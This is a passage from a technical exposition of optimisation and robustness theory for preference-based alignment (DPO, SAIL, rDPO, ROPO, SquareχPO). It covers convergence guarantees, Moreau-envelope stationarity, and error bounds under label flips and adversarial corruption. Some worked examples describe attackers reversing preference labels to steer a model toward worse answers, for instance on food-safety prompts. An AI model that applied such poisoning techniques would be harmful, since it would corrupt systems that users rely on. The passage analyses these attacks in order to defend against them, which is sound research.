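A weak convexity constant of 42.8 restricts the shape of the objective very little. On the interval from −1 to 1, a wave that rises and falls by 0.1 around its average could complete six full cycles without violating it. Weak convexity therefore allows many local minima, and the online theorems guarantee only approximate stationarity. In the two-response example, when everyone prefers response a and θ is between −1 and 1, the curvature of the nominal loss never falls below about −0.23, far above the −42.8 that the constant permits.

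The factor β needs care. In an appendix, Wu and colleagues convert their constant to the usual DPO scores by multiplying the whole expression by β² and the term in D by a further β. Their proof doesn't support this. Scaling the scores shrinks the derivative of the loss, but it has no effect on how quickly the sampled responses change with θ, so s and s′ stay the same. Putting β only where the scores appear gives

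κ = K²B²(8β + log K + 2βDB).

For pairs with β = 0.1 and B = D = 1, this is 6.8, while the appendix's formula gives 0.36.

### Smoothness assumed and curvature derived

Li and colleagues' constant of 20 covers only the penalty, which enters their objective with a weight of ρβ. At ρ = β = 0.1, it contributes just 0.2. For the rest of the objective, the nominal SAIL loss, they assume smoothness with some constant L_SAIL. The objective as a whole is then weakly convex with

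κ = L_SAIL + ρβκ_R.

Smoothness is a mild assumption here, because with finitely many responses and log-linear probabilities, the nominal loss has continuous second derivatives, which are bounded on any closed, bounded set of weights. But the assumption does not give a value for L_SAIL, so a developer cannot calculate κ from the feature bound and the size of the feasible set alone. L_SAIL is likely to make up most of κ when ρβ is small.

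The derivation for rankings fills this gap. With K = 2 and ρ = 0, the ranking objective is the SAIL loss, so the corrected formula gives that loss a weak-convexity constant of 6.8 at β = 0.1. Li and colleagues' proof uses smoothness only to bound downward curvature, so 6.8 can replace L_SAIL, giving their objective a weak-convexity constant of about 7.0.

Wu and colleagues present their explicit constants as an advance on conditions that Li and colleagues had assumed. The difference is smaller for the revised version of Li and colleagues' paper, which derives the curvature of the penalty and constructs the gradient estimates that its algorithm needs. Of the conditions in that comparison, the revised version assumes only the smoothness of the nominal loss.

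### Restoring convexity near the reference policy

Wu, Liu and colleagues study the nominal SAIL objective without an adversary and look for conditions that give it the stronger curvature a global guarantee needs. They assume that features have length at most 1 and that, under every permitted policy, the features vary by some minimum amount in every direction. Their first theorem states that the loss is strongly convex wherever β times the distance from the reference weights stays below about 0.174. In that region, every margin is below 0.35 in absolute value, so the model gives no response more than a 59% chance of beating another.

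Even this modest claim fails when β is small. In the two-response example with β = 0.1 and annotators who all prefer a, the loss exceeds log 2 by 0.0119 at θ = −0.5, 0.0202 at θ = −1 and 0.0232 at θ = −1.5. The value at the midpoint is higher than the average of the two ends, 0.0176, so the loss isn't convex there, even though β times the distance is at most 0.15. As in the appendix on rankings, the condition wrongly assumes that a small β also slows the change in the sampled responses.

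Their remedy, which doesn't depend on that theorem, adds to the SAIL loss γ times the KL divergence of the current policy from the reference policy, with the expectation taken under the reference policy. For a log-linear policy, the second derivative of this divergence along a line is the variance of the features under the current policy, averaged over prompts. By assumption, this variance is at least v > 0. If the SAIL loss is κ-weakly convex, any γ above κ/v therefore makes the sum strongly convex on the feasible set.

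The added penalty also changes what the model learns. In the two-response example, β = 1, everyone prefers response a, and θ must lie between −1 and 1. A penalty with γ = 1.2 is then just enough to make the objective convex. The best permitted policy produces response a 73% of the time without this penalty and about 62% of the time with it.

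## Moreau-envelope stationarity: what it certifies and what it allows

Without convexity, we can no longer prove that training approaches the lowest loss. For online training, Li et al. and Wu et al. instead prove that it approaches a stationary point of the robust objective. Because that objective has corners, both papers measure progress by the gradient of the Moreau envelope, which still works near a corner.

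### The envelope and the proximal point

The Moreau envelope of a function f is

f_λ(θ) = minimum over u of [f(u) + ‖u − θ‖² / (2λ)],

where λ is now a smoothing parameter. The second term penalises moving u away from θ. The u that gives the minimum is the proximal point, written θ̂. A smaller λ makes moving more expensive, so the envelope follows f more closely.

Take f(θ) = |θ| and a positive θ. Moving u from θ towards zero lowers |u| at a rate of 1 and raises the penalty at a rate equal to the distance moved divided by λ. The two rates balance at a distance of λ, so the proximal point is θ − λ when θ is above λ. For a smaller θ, u reaches the corner at zero first, and the proximal point is zero. The envelope is θ − λ/2 in the first case and θ² / (2λ) in the second, which rounds off the corner. With λ = 1, this gives:

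| θ | Slope of abs(θ) | Proximal point | Envelope | Envelope gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |

The slope in the second column does not measure progress toward the minimum. A subgradient method that starts at θ = 1 with steps of 0.3 visits 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2, then alternates between 0.1 and −0.2. The slope has magnitude 1 at every one of these points, even those close to the minimum. *Convergence of a Stochastic Gradient Method with Momentum for Non-Smooth Non-Convex Optimization* (2020) notes that this can happen even when the function is convex and has a gradient at every point the algorithm reaches. The envelope gradient does shrink as θ approaches zero.

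For a κ-weakly convex function f, λ must be below 1/κ. The penalty then curves upwards more strongly than f can curve downwards, so each point has only one proximal point and the envelope has a gradient everywhere. For example, f(u) = |u² − 1| has κ = 2, so λ must be below 0.5. With λ = 1, the point θ = 0 has two proximal points, −1 and 1. With λ = 0.4, its only proximal point is 0 itself, so the envelope gradient there is zero, although 0 is a local maximum of f.

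### Two facts that follow from a small envelope gradient

The envelope gradient has a simple formula. Fix u at the proximal point of some θ and let only θ vary. The expression f(θ̂) + ‖θ̂ − θ‖² / (2λ) is then never below the envelope, because the envelope takes the minimum over all u, and the two are equal at the original θ. Two differentiable functions that touch in this way have the same gradient at the point of contact, so

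∇f_λ(θ) = (θ − θ̂) / λ.

The distance from θ to its proximal point θ̂ is therefore λ times the length of the envelope gradient. This gives the first certified fact, that the current weights are close to θ̂ when the envelope gradient is small.

Second, θ̂ is nearly stationary. Because θ̂ minimises f(u) + ‖u − θ‖² / (2λ), zero is a subgradient of that sum at u = θ̂. The penalty contributes (θ̂ − θ) / λ, so f must have the subgradient (θ − θ̂) / λ there to cancel it, and this is the envelope gradient at θ. If the envelope gradient at θ has length 0.1, f has a subgradient of length 0.1 at θ̂.

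The loss at θ̂ is also no higher than at θ, because u = θ is one of the candidates in the minimization that defines θ̂. For pairs, with all of Wu and colleagues' bounds set to 1, κ is 42.8 and λ = 1/(2κ) is about 0.012. An envelope gradient of length 0.1 then means that the current weights θ are within 0.0012 of the proximal point θ̂. No margin differs between the two by more than 0.003, so they describe practically the same model.

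### No matching bound at the weights themselves

A small envelope gradient guarantees that θ̂ is nearly stationary, but not that θ, the point algorithms return, is. Li and colleagues prove that no general bound of this kind exists for θ, with |θ| as the counterexample. When λ = 1 and θ is between 0 and 1, the envelope gradient is θ, while the only subgradient is 1. The ratio of the subgradient to the envelope gradient is 1/θ, which grows without limit as θ approaches zero, so no constant multiple of the envelope gradient can bound the subgradient, even for convex functions.

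In the other direction, Li and colleagues show that every subgradient at θ is at least 1 − κλ times as long as the envelope gradient. With λ = 1/(2κ), a subgradient of length 0.1 at the returned weights guarantees that the envelope gradient has length at most 0.2. A short subgradient is therefore good evidence of near-stationarity, though a long one is not evidence against it.

Li and colleagues suggest approximating θ̂ after training to get a point that is itself nearly stationary. The developer reruns the same stochastic method from the returned weights, with the quadratic penalty added to the objective, and stops when the penalised objective has a small enough subgradient.

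This stopping rule has the same problem at corners as the raw slope. For |θ|, suppose training returned θ = 0.01 and the second run has reached u = 0.001. The proximal point is 0, so u is only 0.001 away, but the penalised objective |u| + (u − 0.01)² / 2 has a slope of 0.991 there. The slope stays near 1 until u lands exactly on zero, which a method with random steps will rarely do. The robust objectives have corners where margins are zero, and a wide enough band puts the margins of closely contested comparisons there, so a developer may never see the rule satisfied for those comparisons.

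### How the convergence proof works

Both algorithms repeat the same step. The current model generates a batch of responses, an annotator or reward model labels them, and the algorithm forms a stochastic gradient that includes the score-function term. It subtracts η times that gradient from the weights and, if they have left the permitted set, moves them to the nearest point in it. After T steps, it returns the weights from one step, chosen uniformly at random.

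The offline proof tracked the distance to a global minimiser, which does not work without convexity. The online proof tracks the envelope J_λ of the robust objective J, and the current proximal point θ̂ₜ takes the place of the global minimiser. Since θ̂ₜ is one candidate in the minimum that defines the envelope at the next weights,

J_λ(θₜ₊₁) ≤ J(θ̂ₜ) + ‖θₜ₊₁ − θ̂ₜ‖² / (2λ).

The step from θₜ to θₜ₊₁ must therefore, on average, bring the weights closer to θ̂ₜ. Weak convexity ensures this. The function J(u) + ‖u − θₜ‖² / (2λ) has upward curvature of at least 1/λ − κ and its minimum is at θ̂ₜ. It follows that the average stochastic gradient gₜ satisfies

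gₜ · (θₜ − θ̂ₜ) ≥ (1/λ − κ) ‖θₜ − θ̂ₜ‖².

So the step −ηgₜ points at least partly towards θ̂ₜ. Expanding the squared distance and substituting θₜ − θ̂ₜ = λ∇J_λ(θₜ) gives, on average over the random draws,

J_λ(θₜ₊₁) ≤ J_λ(θₜ) − η(1 − κλ) ‖∇J_λ(θₜ)‖² + η²G² / (2λ),

where G² bounds the average squared length of a stochastic gradient. The middle term is the progress from the step and the last term is the cost of its noise. When we add up all T steps, the envelope values cancel except for the first and last, and the total fall cannot exceed Δ, the gap between the envelope at the start and the lowest value of J. The best constant step size then gives

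average of ‖∇J_λ(θₜ)‖² ≤ √(2ΔG² / (λT)) / (1 − κλ).

The sum controls only the average over the steps, so the algorithms return the weights from a step chosen uniformly at random, where the expected value equals that average. Averaging the weights instead, as the offline algorithm does, requires convexity. The proof gives no separate bound for the final weights, which developers would normally keep.

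Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2018) introduced this argument in *Stochastic subgradient method converges at the rate O(k^(−1/4))*. Their longer paper, *Stochastic model-based minimization of weakly convex functions* (2018), shows that the gap in function value itself shrinks like 1/√t in the convex case. Researchers still use the envelope gradient as the measure for weakly convex problems, as in *Step-Size Stability in Stochastic Optimization* (2026).

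The new part of the two preference papers is the proof that their objectives meet the conditions. Wu and colleagues, for example, must find a valid gradient when several rankings tie for the highest loss. Such ties are common online because the model can write the same response twice in one list. They break ties by a fixed rule and prove that the gradient of any tied ranking is valid.

Their stated bounds are a little weaker than the one above. Wu and colleagues' bound has an extra factor of 2, so it requires four times as many steps, although they note that the sharper inequality also holds. With λ = 1/(2κ), Li and colleagues' bound requires twice as many steps because they bound the noise term using the envelope's smoothness.

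Both theorems also hold when ρ = 0. Li and colleagues point out that this case gives a convergence guarantee for ordinary SAIL, so the guarantee is about optimisation and would be just as strong for a developer who trusted every label.

### The cost of a small gradient

Both papers give a rate of 1/ε² draws, where ε bounds the expected squared length of the envelope gradient, not the length itself. To bound the length by δ, a developer must set ε = δ², so the number of draws grows as 1/δ⁴. This matches the rate in Davis and Drusvyatskiy's title, where the length shrinks like k^(−1/4) after k steps. Reducing the length from 0.1 to 0.01 takes 10,000 times as many steps, whereas reducing the offline gap in loss by the same factor takes 100 times as many.

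The constants are also much larger than offline, partly because the score-function term can make a stochastic gradient much longer. As before, B bounds the features and D the distance from the reference weights. From the same bounds that gave κ, Wu and colleagues obtain

G² = 8K²B² [1 + K²(log K + 2DB)²].

With λ = 1/(2κ), their step count is 64κΔG² / ε². If training starts at the reference policy, the starting loss is log K!, and since the loss cannot be negative, Δ is at most log K!. The table below uses these values with B = D = 1. Its last column applies Li and colleagues' formula with β = 1, ρ = 0.05 and one comparison per step. They do not state a value for their assumed smoothness constant, so the column uses the weak-convexity constant of 42.8 instead.

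| | Wu and colleagues, K = 2 | Wu and colleagues, K = 4 | Li and colleagues, K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ | 42.8 | 182.2 | 43.8 |
| G² | 960 | 23,600 | 1,310 |
| Largest Δ | 0.69 | 3.18 | 0.69 |
| Steps for length 1 | 1.8 million | 870 million | 1.3 million |
| Steps for length 0.1 | 18 billion | 8.7 trillion | 13 billion |

Every step needs new responses and at least one new label, so no group of human annotators could supply the labels for the last row. A reward model could supply more, but 18 billion is still far beyond an ordinary training run. Wu and colleagues summarise the dependence on list length as K⁶, up to logarithmic factors, but this treats Δ as a constant. Since log K! grows roughly like K log K, the bound for training from the reference grows like K⁷.

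These are worst-case bounds, so training may need far fewer steps. A case small enough to compute exactly shows how many fewer, and what kind of model can satisfy the guarantee.

### A stationary point that picks the worse answer

In the earlier example, a prompt has two possible responses, a and b, and the model writes a with probability σ(θ). Suppose a is preferred in 90% of observed labels. The band has radius ρ = 0.05, β is 1, the reference weight is 0, and θ must stay between −10 and 10. This setting satisfies Li and colleagues' limit on ρ because b is still preferred in 10% of labels.

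The two samples differ with probability 2σ(θ)σ(−θ). When they do, the adversary lowers the preference for a to 0.85 if θ is positive and raises it to 0.95 if θ is negative. When they are the same, the loss is log 2. The robust objective is therefore

J(θ) = log 2 + 2σ(θ)σ(−θ) · [log(1 + exp(θ)) − pθ − log 2],

with p = 0.85 for positive θ and p = 0.95 for negative θ.

| θ | Chance of writing a | J(θ) | Slope |
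|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.005% | 0.6939 | 0.0007 |
| −7 | 0.09% | 0.7040 | 0.0091 |
| −2 | 11.9% | 0.9732 | 0.0388 |
| −1.76 | 14.7% | 0.9781 | 0 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.6931 | from −0.225 to −0.175 |
| 1.04 | 73.9% | 0.6027 | 0 |
| 5.58 | 99.6% | 0.6943 | 0 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.6932 | −0.00006 |

The global minimum is near θ = 1.04. The point −10 is a local minimum, because the objective rises to its right and the limit on θ prevents any move to its left. At −10, in all but about one case in 22,000, the model writes the response that 90% of annotators reject. The theorem's guarantee still allows this point because both papers build the limit on the weights into the objective, which makes a point on the edge exactly stationary if the loss could fall only by leaving the permitted set. The proximal point of −10 is −10 itself, so its envelope gradient is zero and a smaller ε doesn't exclude it.

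The peaks at −1.76 and 5.58 are stationary, so they also pass. Every θ from −10 to −7 has an envelope gradient below 0.01, so a developer who asked for that accuracy would have to accept any of them. The point 10, where the model almost always writes the better response, is another local minimum. Its loss is only 0.0007 below the loss at −10, where the model almost always writes the worse response, because at both points the model almost never produces a pair for annotators to tell apart.

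The score-function term causes this by lowering the loss through making mixed pairs rarer. It happens even without the adversary, since with ρ = 0 the loss at −10 is still 0.6939 and −10 is still a local minimum. An algorithm that left the term out would move right from −10, very slowly at first, and stop near θ = 1.73, where the model writes *a* 85% of the time. Online methods that ignore the term therefore avoid this bad stationary point, but the convergence proofs don't cover them because their updates don't follow the gradient of the objective.

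The same example shows how loose the step counts are. With D = 10, Li and colleagues' constants and the known Δ of about 0.09 give 200 billion steps for an envelope gradient of length 0.1. On the permitted interval, the downward curvature of J is at most about 0.23, and the average squared length of a stochastic gradient is at most about 0.39. With these values, the same formula gives about 2,600 steps. The theorem can therefore greatly overestimate how many steps training needs and still not rule out the stationary point at −10.

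### Does training reach such points?

Training normally starts at the reference policy, which in this example is enough to avoid the bad minimum. The slope at θ = 0 is negative on both sides of the corner, so descent moves right, towards 1.04. To reach −10, the loss would first have to rise from 0.693 to 0.978. A method that never raises the loss also cannot end at −10, because the loss there is slightly higher than at the start. The convergence theorems hold for any permitted starting point, so they don't use this argument.

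A different starting point changes the outcome. Suppose the developer first trains offline on this comparison with labels that an attacker has reversed, which moves θ to −3, and then begins online training with the original reference policy still in the loss. Although 90% of the new labels favour a, −3 lies to the left of the peak at −1.76, so following the exact gradient moves θ further left, towards −10.

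With more than one prompt, training can end at a bad policy even when it starts at the reference. A constructed example has two weights, θ₁ on confident wording and θ₂ on mentioning the toxin, each limited to the range from −10 to 10. On 90% of prompts, the better answer has features (1, 0) and the worse one has (0, 0). The other 10% are about food safety. On these, the better answer is much less confident and mentions the toxin, so its features are (−4, 1), while the worse answer again has (0, 0). On every prompt, 90% of labels favour the better answer, and β and ρ are as before.

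The margin for the careful food-safety answer is θ₂ − 4θ₁. Training starts from zero and follows the exact gradient in small steps. It raises θ₁ because confidence is rewarded on most prompts. By the time θ₁ reaches about 0.5, the margin has fallen below −1.76. The slope for food-safety prompts then changes sign, and training starts to lower θ₂, the weight on mentioning the toxin. The loss settles near 0.612, with θ₁ near 1.04, and the model almost never writes the careful answer. Setting θ₂ to about 5.2 instead would minimize the loss on both kinds of prompt and bring the overall loss to 0.603.

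Every label in this case is at least 90% reliable, and training never raises the loss. The average loss ends within 0.01 of the global minimum, so even a fairly tight bound on this gap would not reveal the failure on a tenth of the prompts.

A second objection is that the two-response example depends on the model writing the same text twice, which rarely happens with long answers. This objection is weaker for log-linear policies, because the example only requires the model's samples to have nearly equal implicit scores. Suppose that a and b each stand for a million different wordings, and that all wordings of one answer have the same features. Two samples will almost never be identical, but two wordings of b still have a margin of zero and a loss of log 2. If the reference policy gives the two groups equal probability, every number in the table stays the same. The objection has more force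 when different wordings of the same advice can have quite different scores.

### Conditions that would give a global result

One sufficient condition is that the gradient can be small only where the loss is nearly minimal. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality makes this precise. It requires a constant c > 0 such that, at every permitted θ, each subgradient v satisfies

‖v‖² ≥ 2c [J(θ) − min J].

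A proximal point with a subgradient of length δ would then have a loss within δ² / (2c) of the minimum. It is therefore natural to bound the squared length, and reaching a loss gap of γ would take on the order of 1/(c²γ²) steps, the same dependence on γ as in the offline rate. Li and colleagues note that earlier analyses of preference objectives often assumed conditions of this type. Li and colleagues assume only that the nominal loss is smooth, so their theorem applies more widely but does not establish that the loss is near its global minimum.

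In the two-response example, the PL inequality fails on the interval from −10 to 10 for every c, because −10 is stationary but its loss is 0.091 above the minimum. On the interval from −1 to 2, the inequality holds with c of about 0.034. A subgradient of length 0.01 there guarantees a loss within 0.0015 of the minimum, but one of length 0.1 guarantees only a loss within 0.15, which is no help because the reference policy is already within 0.091.

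A developer could therefore try to keep the weights close to the reference, but choosing the interval from −1 to 2 required knowing the shape of the objective in advance. A developer could also add the KL penalty of Wu, Liu and colleagues, which restores strong convexity if it is large enough but changes which policy is best. Either approach would give a result about the robust loss on observed labels, and a claim about clean preferences would need a separate regret bound.

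## Bounds on distance from the clean preferences, offline and online

Convergence theorems show how quickly an algorithm lowers a loss computed from the observed labels. Other theorems bound how far the trained model ends up from the clean preferences. Some bound the error in its predicted probabilities or weights. Most also bound the value gap, which is the average clean reward of a good policy minus that of the trained one. Part of each error shrinks as labels accumulate, but under most kinds of corruption another part doesn't.

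### What random flips do to ordinary DPO

Liang and colleagues proved that flipping labels at rate ε shifts the probability that DPO fits to a comparison by 2ε|P − 1/2|, where P is the probability under clean labels. If ε is below one half, the fitted probability moves towards 1/2 without reaching it, so the model still favours the response that people prefer.

How much clean reward the model loses from the remaining error depends on β, and when β is small it loses almost no reward as long as the order is right. Suppose the reference policy writes both responses equally often in the earlier example, where flips reduce a 90% preference to 74%. With β = 1, the trained model writes the better response 74% of the time instead of 90%. The responses differ by 2.20 in clean reward, so the model loses 0.35 on average. With β = 0.1, the noisy margin gives the better response odds of about 35,000 to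 1, and the loss is below 0.0001.

However, DPO keeps the right order only on comparisons it fits directly. A log-linear model also combines estimates from different comparisons, and flips shrink large preferences more than small ones. Suppose a toxin warning adds 4.2 to an answer's reward and each cited source adds 2, and the data compare answers that differ either by the warning or by one source. People would then prefer a warning to two sources 55% of the time. After flips at ε = 0.2, DPO with β = 1 learns 1.33 for the warning and 0.99 for a source, so the trained model favors the two sources 66% of the time, and more labels of the same kind would not correct the error.

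### The error of rDPO when the flip rate is known

Because rDPO removes the average effect of the flips, it would recover 4.2 and 2 in that example. Chowdhury and colleagues bound its error with a finite number of labels. For a log-linear policy with d features and n labels whose features vary in every direction, the value gap is at most of order

√c / (sβ(1 − 2ε)) × √(d/n).

This leaves out a constant and the size of the largest reward. The number c measures coverage, and s is the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the permitted margins.

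The expected gradient of the rDPO loss is zero at the true weights, but on a finite dataset the labels add noise to the average gradient. The correction for flips increases the distance between the two possible label values from 1 to 1/(1 − 2ε), which gives noise of order √(d/n) / (1 − 2ε). This noise moves the estimate away from the true weights, by less when the loss has greater curvature. The curvature is at least s times the variation in the features, so the bound on the estimate's distance from the true weights is divided by s.

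The factor s is about 0.20 if no margin exceeds 1, 0.045 if none exceeds 3, and 0.0066 if none exceeds 5. Labels provide little information about the size of a strong preference, since raising a reward difference from 5 to 6 only changes the chance of winning from 99.3% to 99.8%. The error bound therefore grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

As an example of how c can vary, suppose the only feature is whether a response mentions the toxin, and the reference policy mentions it 10% of the time. The feature's variance is 0.09 under the reference policy and at most 0.25 under any policy, so c is 0.25/0.09, or about 2.8. If the reference policy mentions the toxin only once in 10,000 responses, c is about 2,500. The bound on the error scales with the square root of c, so it is about 30 times larger in the second case.

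With two features, c = 2.8, β = 1, ε = 0.2 and margins up to 1, the formula gives a gap of 0.1 at about 40,000 labels. With margins up to 3, the same gap requires about 750,000 labels. The required number is proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε)², so a flip rate of 0.4 requires 25 times as many labels as clean data.

If some features barely vary in the data, Chowdhury and colleagues' proof adds a term of order n^(−1/4), and halving that term takes 16 times as many labels. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, show that the same rDPO policy achieves the faster n^(−1/2) rate. Both proofs add a little artificial variation to the data in every direction, which introduces an error proportional to the square root of the amount added. Chowdhury and colleagues add variation of order √(d/n), while Zhou, Wu and Orabona need only about d/n.

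These errors vanish only if the developer knows ε. If the developer assumes a rate ε′, rDPO multiplies each preference's distance from an even split by (1 − 2ε) / (1 − 2ε′), regardless of the number of labels. A wrong ε′ below one half therefore changes the strength of each fitted preference but not its direction.

### A fixed share of bad labels

An attacker who can alter any 5% or so of the labels can cause an error that no method removes. Suppose one population prefers the first of two responses by 55% to 45%, and another prefers the second by the same amount. By reversing about 5% of the labels, the attacker can make either dataset show an even split. The two datasets then look the same, so a learner must choose the same policy for both populations. The responses differ in reward by 0.20, so a policy that writes the first response with probability p loses 0.20(1 − p) in reward with the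 first population and 0.20p with the second. One of these losses is at least 0.10, twice the corrupted share.

Zhou, Wu and Orabona cite a lower bound of the same kind, proportional to the corrupted share α, from work on offline reinforcement learning where the learner observes rewards. They argue that the bound also applies to learning from preferences, because preferences are at least as hard to learn from as rewards.

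The upper bounds have a sampling term of order √(d/n) and a corruption term that doesn't depend on n. If the data cover every feature well, the corruption term is α / (sξ), where ξ is the average squared difference between the two responses' features in the direction where it is smallest. Without uniform coverage, the corruption term grows like √α.

The square root comes from attacks on rare features. Suppose a feature matters in a fraction q of the comparisons, and the attacker corrupts a fraction α of all labels, choosing only from those comparisons. The observed preference there shifts by α/q, up to a limit of 1. Averaged over the dataset, the squared error is q × (α/q)² = α²/q, so the root-mean-square error is α/√q. If the attacker corrupts 1% of the labels, the error is 0.01 when the feature matters in every comparison and 0.1, which is √α, when it matters in only 1% of them.

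The earlier food-safety attack, which reversed 100 of 150 labels on the subject, is of this type. If the clean preference for the better answer is 90%, the altered labels favor it 37% of the time. A dataset a hundred times larger with the same proportions gives the same 37%, so more data only makes the model more certain of the wrong answer.

We can estimate when extra labels stop being useful by setting the two error terms equal. Ignoring constants, √(d/n) falls below √α once n exceeds d/α, which is 1,000 labels for 10 features and 1% corruption. If the corruption term is α instead of √α, the threshold is d/α², or 100,000 labels. Beyond the threshold, a developer would gain more from finding bad labels than from buying new ones.

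If the attack comes after a privacy step that flips labels at rate ε, the corruption term in Zhou, Wu and Orabona's bound is multiplied by the debiasing factor, 1/(1 − 2ε). They conjecture that the term could be multiplied by only the square root of this factor when the data lack uniform coverage.

### An attacker who also edits the responses

Mandal and colleagues cover tasks with several steps and allow the attacker to edit responses as well as labels. Their method first filters out suspicious features, then fits a reward model by trimming. It repeatedly fits the model and drops the share α of records that are least likely under it.

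Trimming can also remove honest disagreement. Suppose nobody has attacked the data, the clean preferences split 90 to 10 on every comparison, and the developer trims the 10% of records that fit worst. Those records are the minority votes, so trimming removes all of them, and the reward model then predicts preferences as close to unanimous as the limits on its weights allow. The theorem accounts for such errors.

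The residual error in Mandal and colleagues' bounds depends on coverage. Under uniform coverage, it is almost proportional to α. Under a weaker condition, which limits how much more the target policy's features vary than the data's, it grows as α^(1/4). Under a third condition, which is not directly comparable with the second, it grows as √α. For α = 0.01, these powers of α are 0.01, 0.32 and 0.1.

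"Almost proportional" leaves out a large factor. In the version dated July 2026, the bound under uniform coverage contains α × exp(2L + √log(1/(2δα))), where L bounds the length of the feature vectors and 1 − δ is the confidence level. For L = 1, α = 0.01 and 95% confidence, this term is already about 1 before it is divided by ξ. Zhou, Wu and Orabona had found that the proof in an earlier version wrongly omitted the exponential dependence on the reward range.

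Achieving the α^(1/4) rate also takes a lot of computation. Mandal and colleagues use an existing robust reinforcement-learning method that returns a policy and an estimate of its value. To improve the reward function, they have to estimate a slope by calling this method on many randomly changed rewards. For a one-step task with 10 features and α = 0.01, this takes about 100 billion calls, ignoring constants. They obtain the √α rate with far fewer calls by designing a method that also returns the chosen policy's average features, which give the slope directly.

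### Coverage and pessimism

The rDPO bound requires coverage for every policy in the class, including policies that mostly write responses no annotator compared with anything, like the ten-word toxin warning in the earlier example. Zhou, Wu and Orabona note that earlier work proved this requirement necessary for standard DPO, because DPO doesn't account for uncertainty about such responses.

A pessimistic method only needs the data to cover the policy it is meant to match. Zhou, Wu and Orabona's pessimistic version fits a reward model, keeps every reward function close enough to the fit, and picks the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over a reference policy across those functions. If the labels provide little information about the ten-word reply, at least one of the kept functions gives it a low score, and the method avoids it.

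SquareχPO gets a similar effect from the way it converts rewards into probabilities. If u is a response's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the reference, DPO's implicit score is β log u. SquareχPO, like the earlier χPO method, uses β(u + log u). With β = 0.1, if a response that the reference writes once in a million times has a reward advantage of 1 over the usual answer, DPO multiplies its probability by about 22,000, while the χPO formula multiplies it by about 9. An error in the reward of a rare response therefore distorts the trained policy much less.

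Zhou and colleagues prove that, under Huber contamination, SquareχPO's value gap is at most of order

exp(2R) · √C · (√(log N / n) + √α),

where R is the largest reward, N is the number of policies in the class, and C measures how well the reference policy covers the target policy. (The bound has another factor, which is at least 1.) If the target always writes an answer that the reference writes 10% of the time, C is 10.

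Their theorem applies beyond log-linear policies, but it requires the policy class to contain the best policy for a penalised version of the clean reward. By comparison, Chowdhury and colleagues' error bound for neural policies contains a term that remains even with unlimited data.

The constants make SquareχPO's guarantee weak, though. With R = 3, exp(2R) is about 403, so 1% contamination adds at least 40 to the bound on a gap that cannot exceed 3. Reducing this contribution to 0.1 would require contamination of at most one label in 16 million, ignoring the unstated constant.

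Zhou and colleagues expect that a proof making full use of the Huber model would reduce the √α term to α. This is plausible because Huber contamination moves every observed probability by at most α, so the damage cannot be concentrated on a rare subject.

*Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds pessimism to DPO through the training loss, by penalising reward functions that predict a large improvement over a baseline policy. When the reward is rewritten in terms of the policy, as in DPO, the penalty becomes −log π(y | x), averaged over responses from the baseline. This is the ordinary loss for imitating those responses, so the method needs no separate reward model or search over plausible rewards. For a log-linear policy, the extra term is convex in the weights.

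### Losses that limit the pull of a wrong label

Some losses reduce the influence of wrong labels without using the flip rate. A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) is the same constant k for every margin. Under random flips, its average is

(1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(m) + εk.

For any ε below one half, minimising the noisy average therefore gives the same answer as minimising the clean one, so the developer doesn't need to know ε. The sigmoid loss σ(−m) is an example, with k = 1.

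The DPO loss is not symmetric. The sigmoid loss is, but as a result, minimizing it recovers which response is better but not by how much. If 60% of people prefer a response, the average sigmoid loss is lowest when the margin is infinite, just as it would be if everyone preferred that response.

The sigmoid loss is also redescending: a label's influence falls back towards zero when the model strongly favours the opposite answer. This influence is the slope σ(m)σ(−m), which is 0.25 at a margin of zero and 0.045 at −3. Hölder-DPO is a preference loss designed to be redescending. This property helps when wrong labels are isolated, but it also means that correct labels have little influence once the model has become confident in the wrong answer.

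ROPO's loss combines DPO with a symmetric loss. Liang and colleagues define it through its gradient weight, and integrating that weight shows the loss is a multiple of L(m) + aσ(−m), where a is at least 1. The weight peaks near a margin of zero, then falls as the model contradicts the label more strongly, though not to zero. With a = 4, it levels off at 0.64 times its peak.

Chen and colleagues add a separate noise term to the reward difference in each comparison and penalize it by λ per unit. If λ is below 1, the best noise term is zero when the recorded winner's margin is above log(1/λ − 1), and otherwise raises the margin to that level. Substituting this term into the loss gives DPO with its gradient weight capped at λ, and the capped loss is still convex in the margin.

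SquareχPO replaces the log loss with the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, which is at most 1. A label's influence on the fit also falls back toward zero as the predicted probability of that label approaches zero. But with enough labels, minimizing the squared loss still fits the probability observed in the data, flips included, so bounding the effect of a single label does not remove the effect of flips.

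The table compares how strongly each loss raises the recorded winner's margin. The last two columns show the fitted probability when labels are plentiful and the comparison's margin can be set freely. For Chen and colleagues' method, the table includes only the noise terms.

| Loss | Weight at m = 3 | Weight at m = −3 | Fit to observed 74% | Fit to observed 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.95 | 74% | 90% |
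| ROPO, a = 4 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 90% | 98% |
| Noise terms, λ = 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 93% | 98% |
| Squared difference | 0.004 | 0.09 | 74% | 90% |
| Sigmoid | 0.05 | 0.05 | 100% | 100% |

If label flips at a rate of ε = 0.2 have reduced a 90% preference to 74%, ROPO with a = 4 restores it to almost exactly 90%. If there were no flips and people really split 90 to 10, the same setting makes the model overconfident. A developer who uses one of these losses therefore doesn't enter a flip rate, but still chooses a setting with much the same effect.

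ROPO also removes the labels with the highest losses during training. Liang and colleagues show how accurate the model must be for a DPO loss to separate a wrong label from a correct one. If the wrongly and correctly labeled comparisons both have a clean split of 60 to 40, and 30% of labels flip, the model's probabilities must be within 4 percentage points of the best fit to the noisy labels. For 90-to-10 comparisons with 20% flips, being within 24 points is enough, so filtering works best on lopsided comparisons.

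### Flips and biases that differ between comparisons

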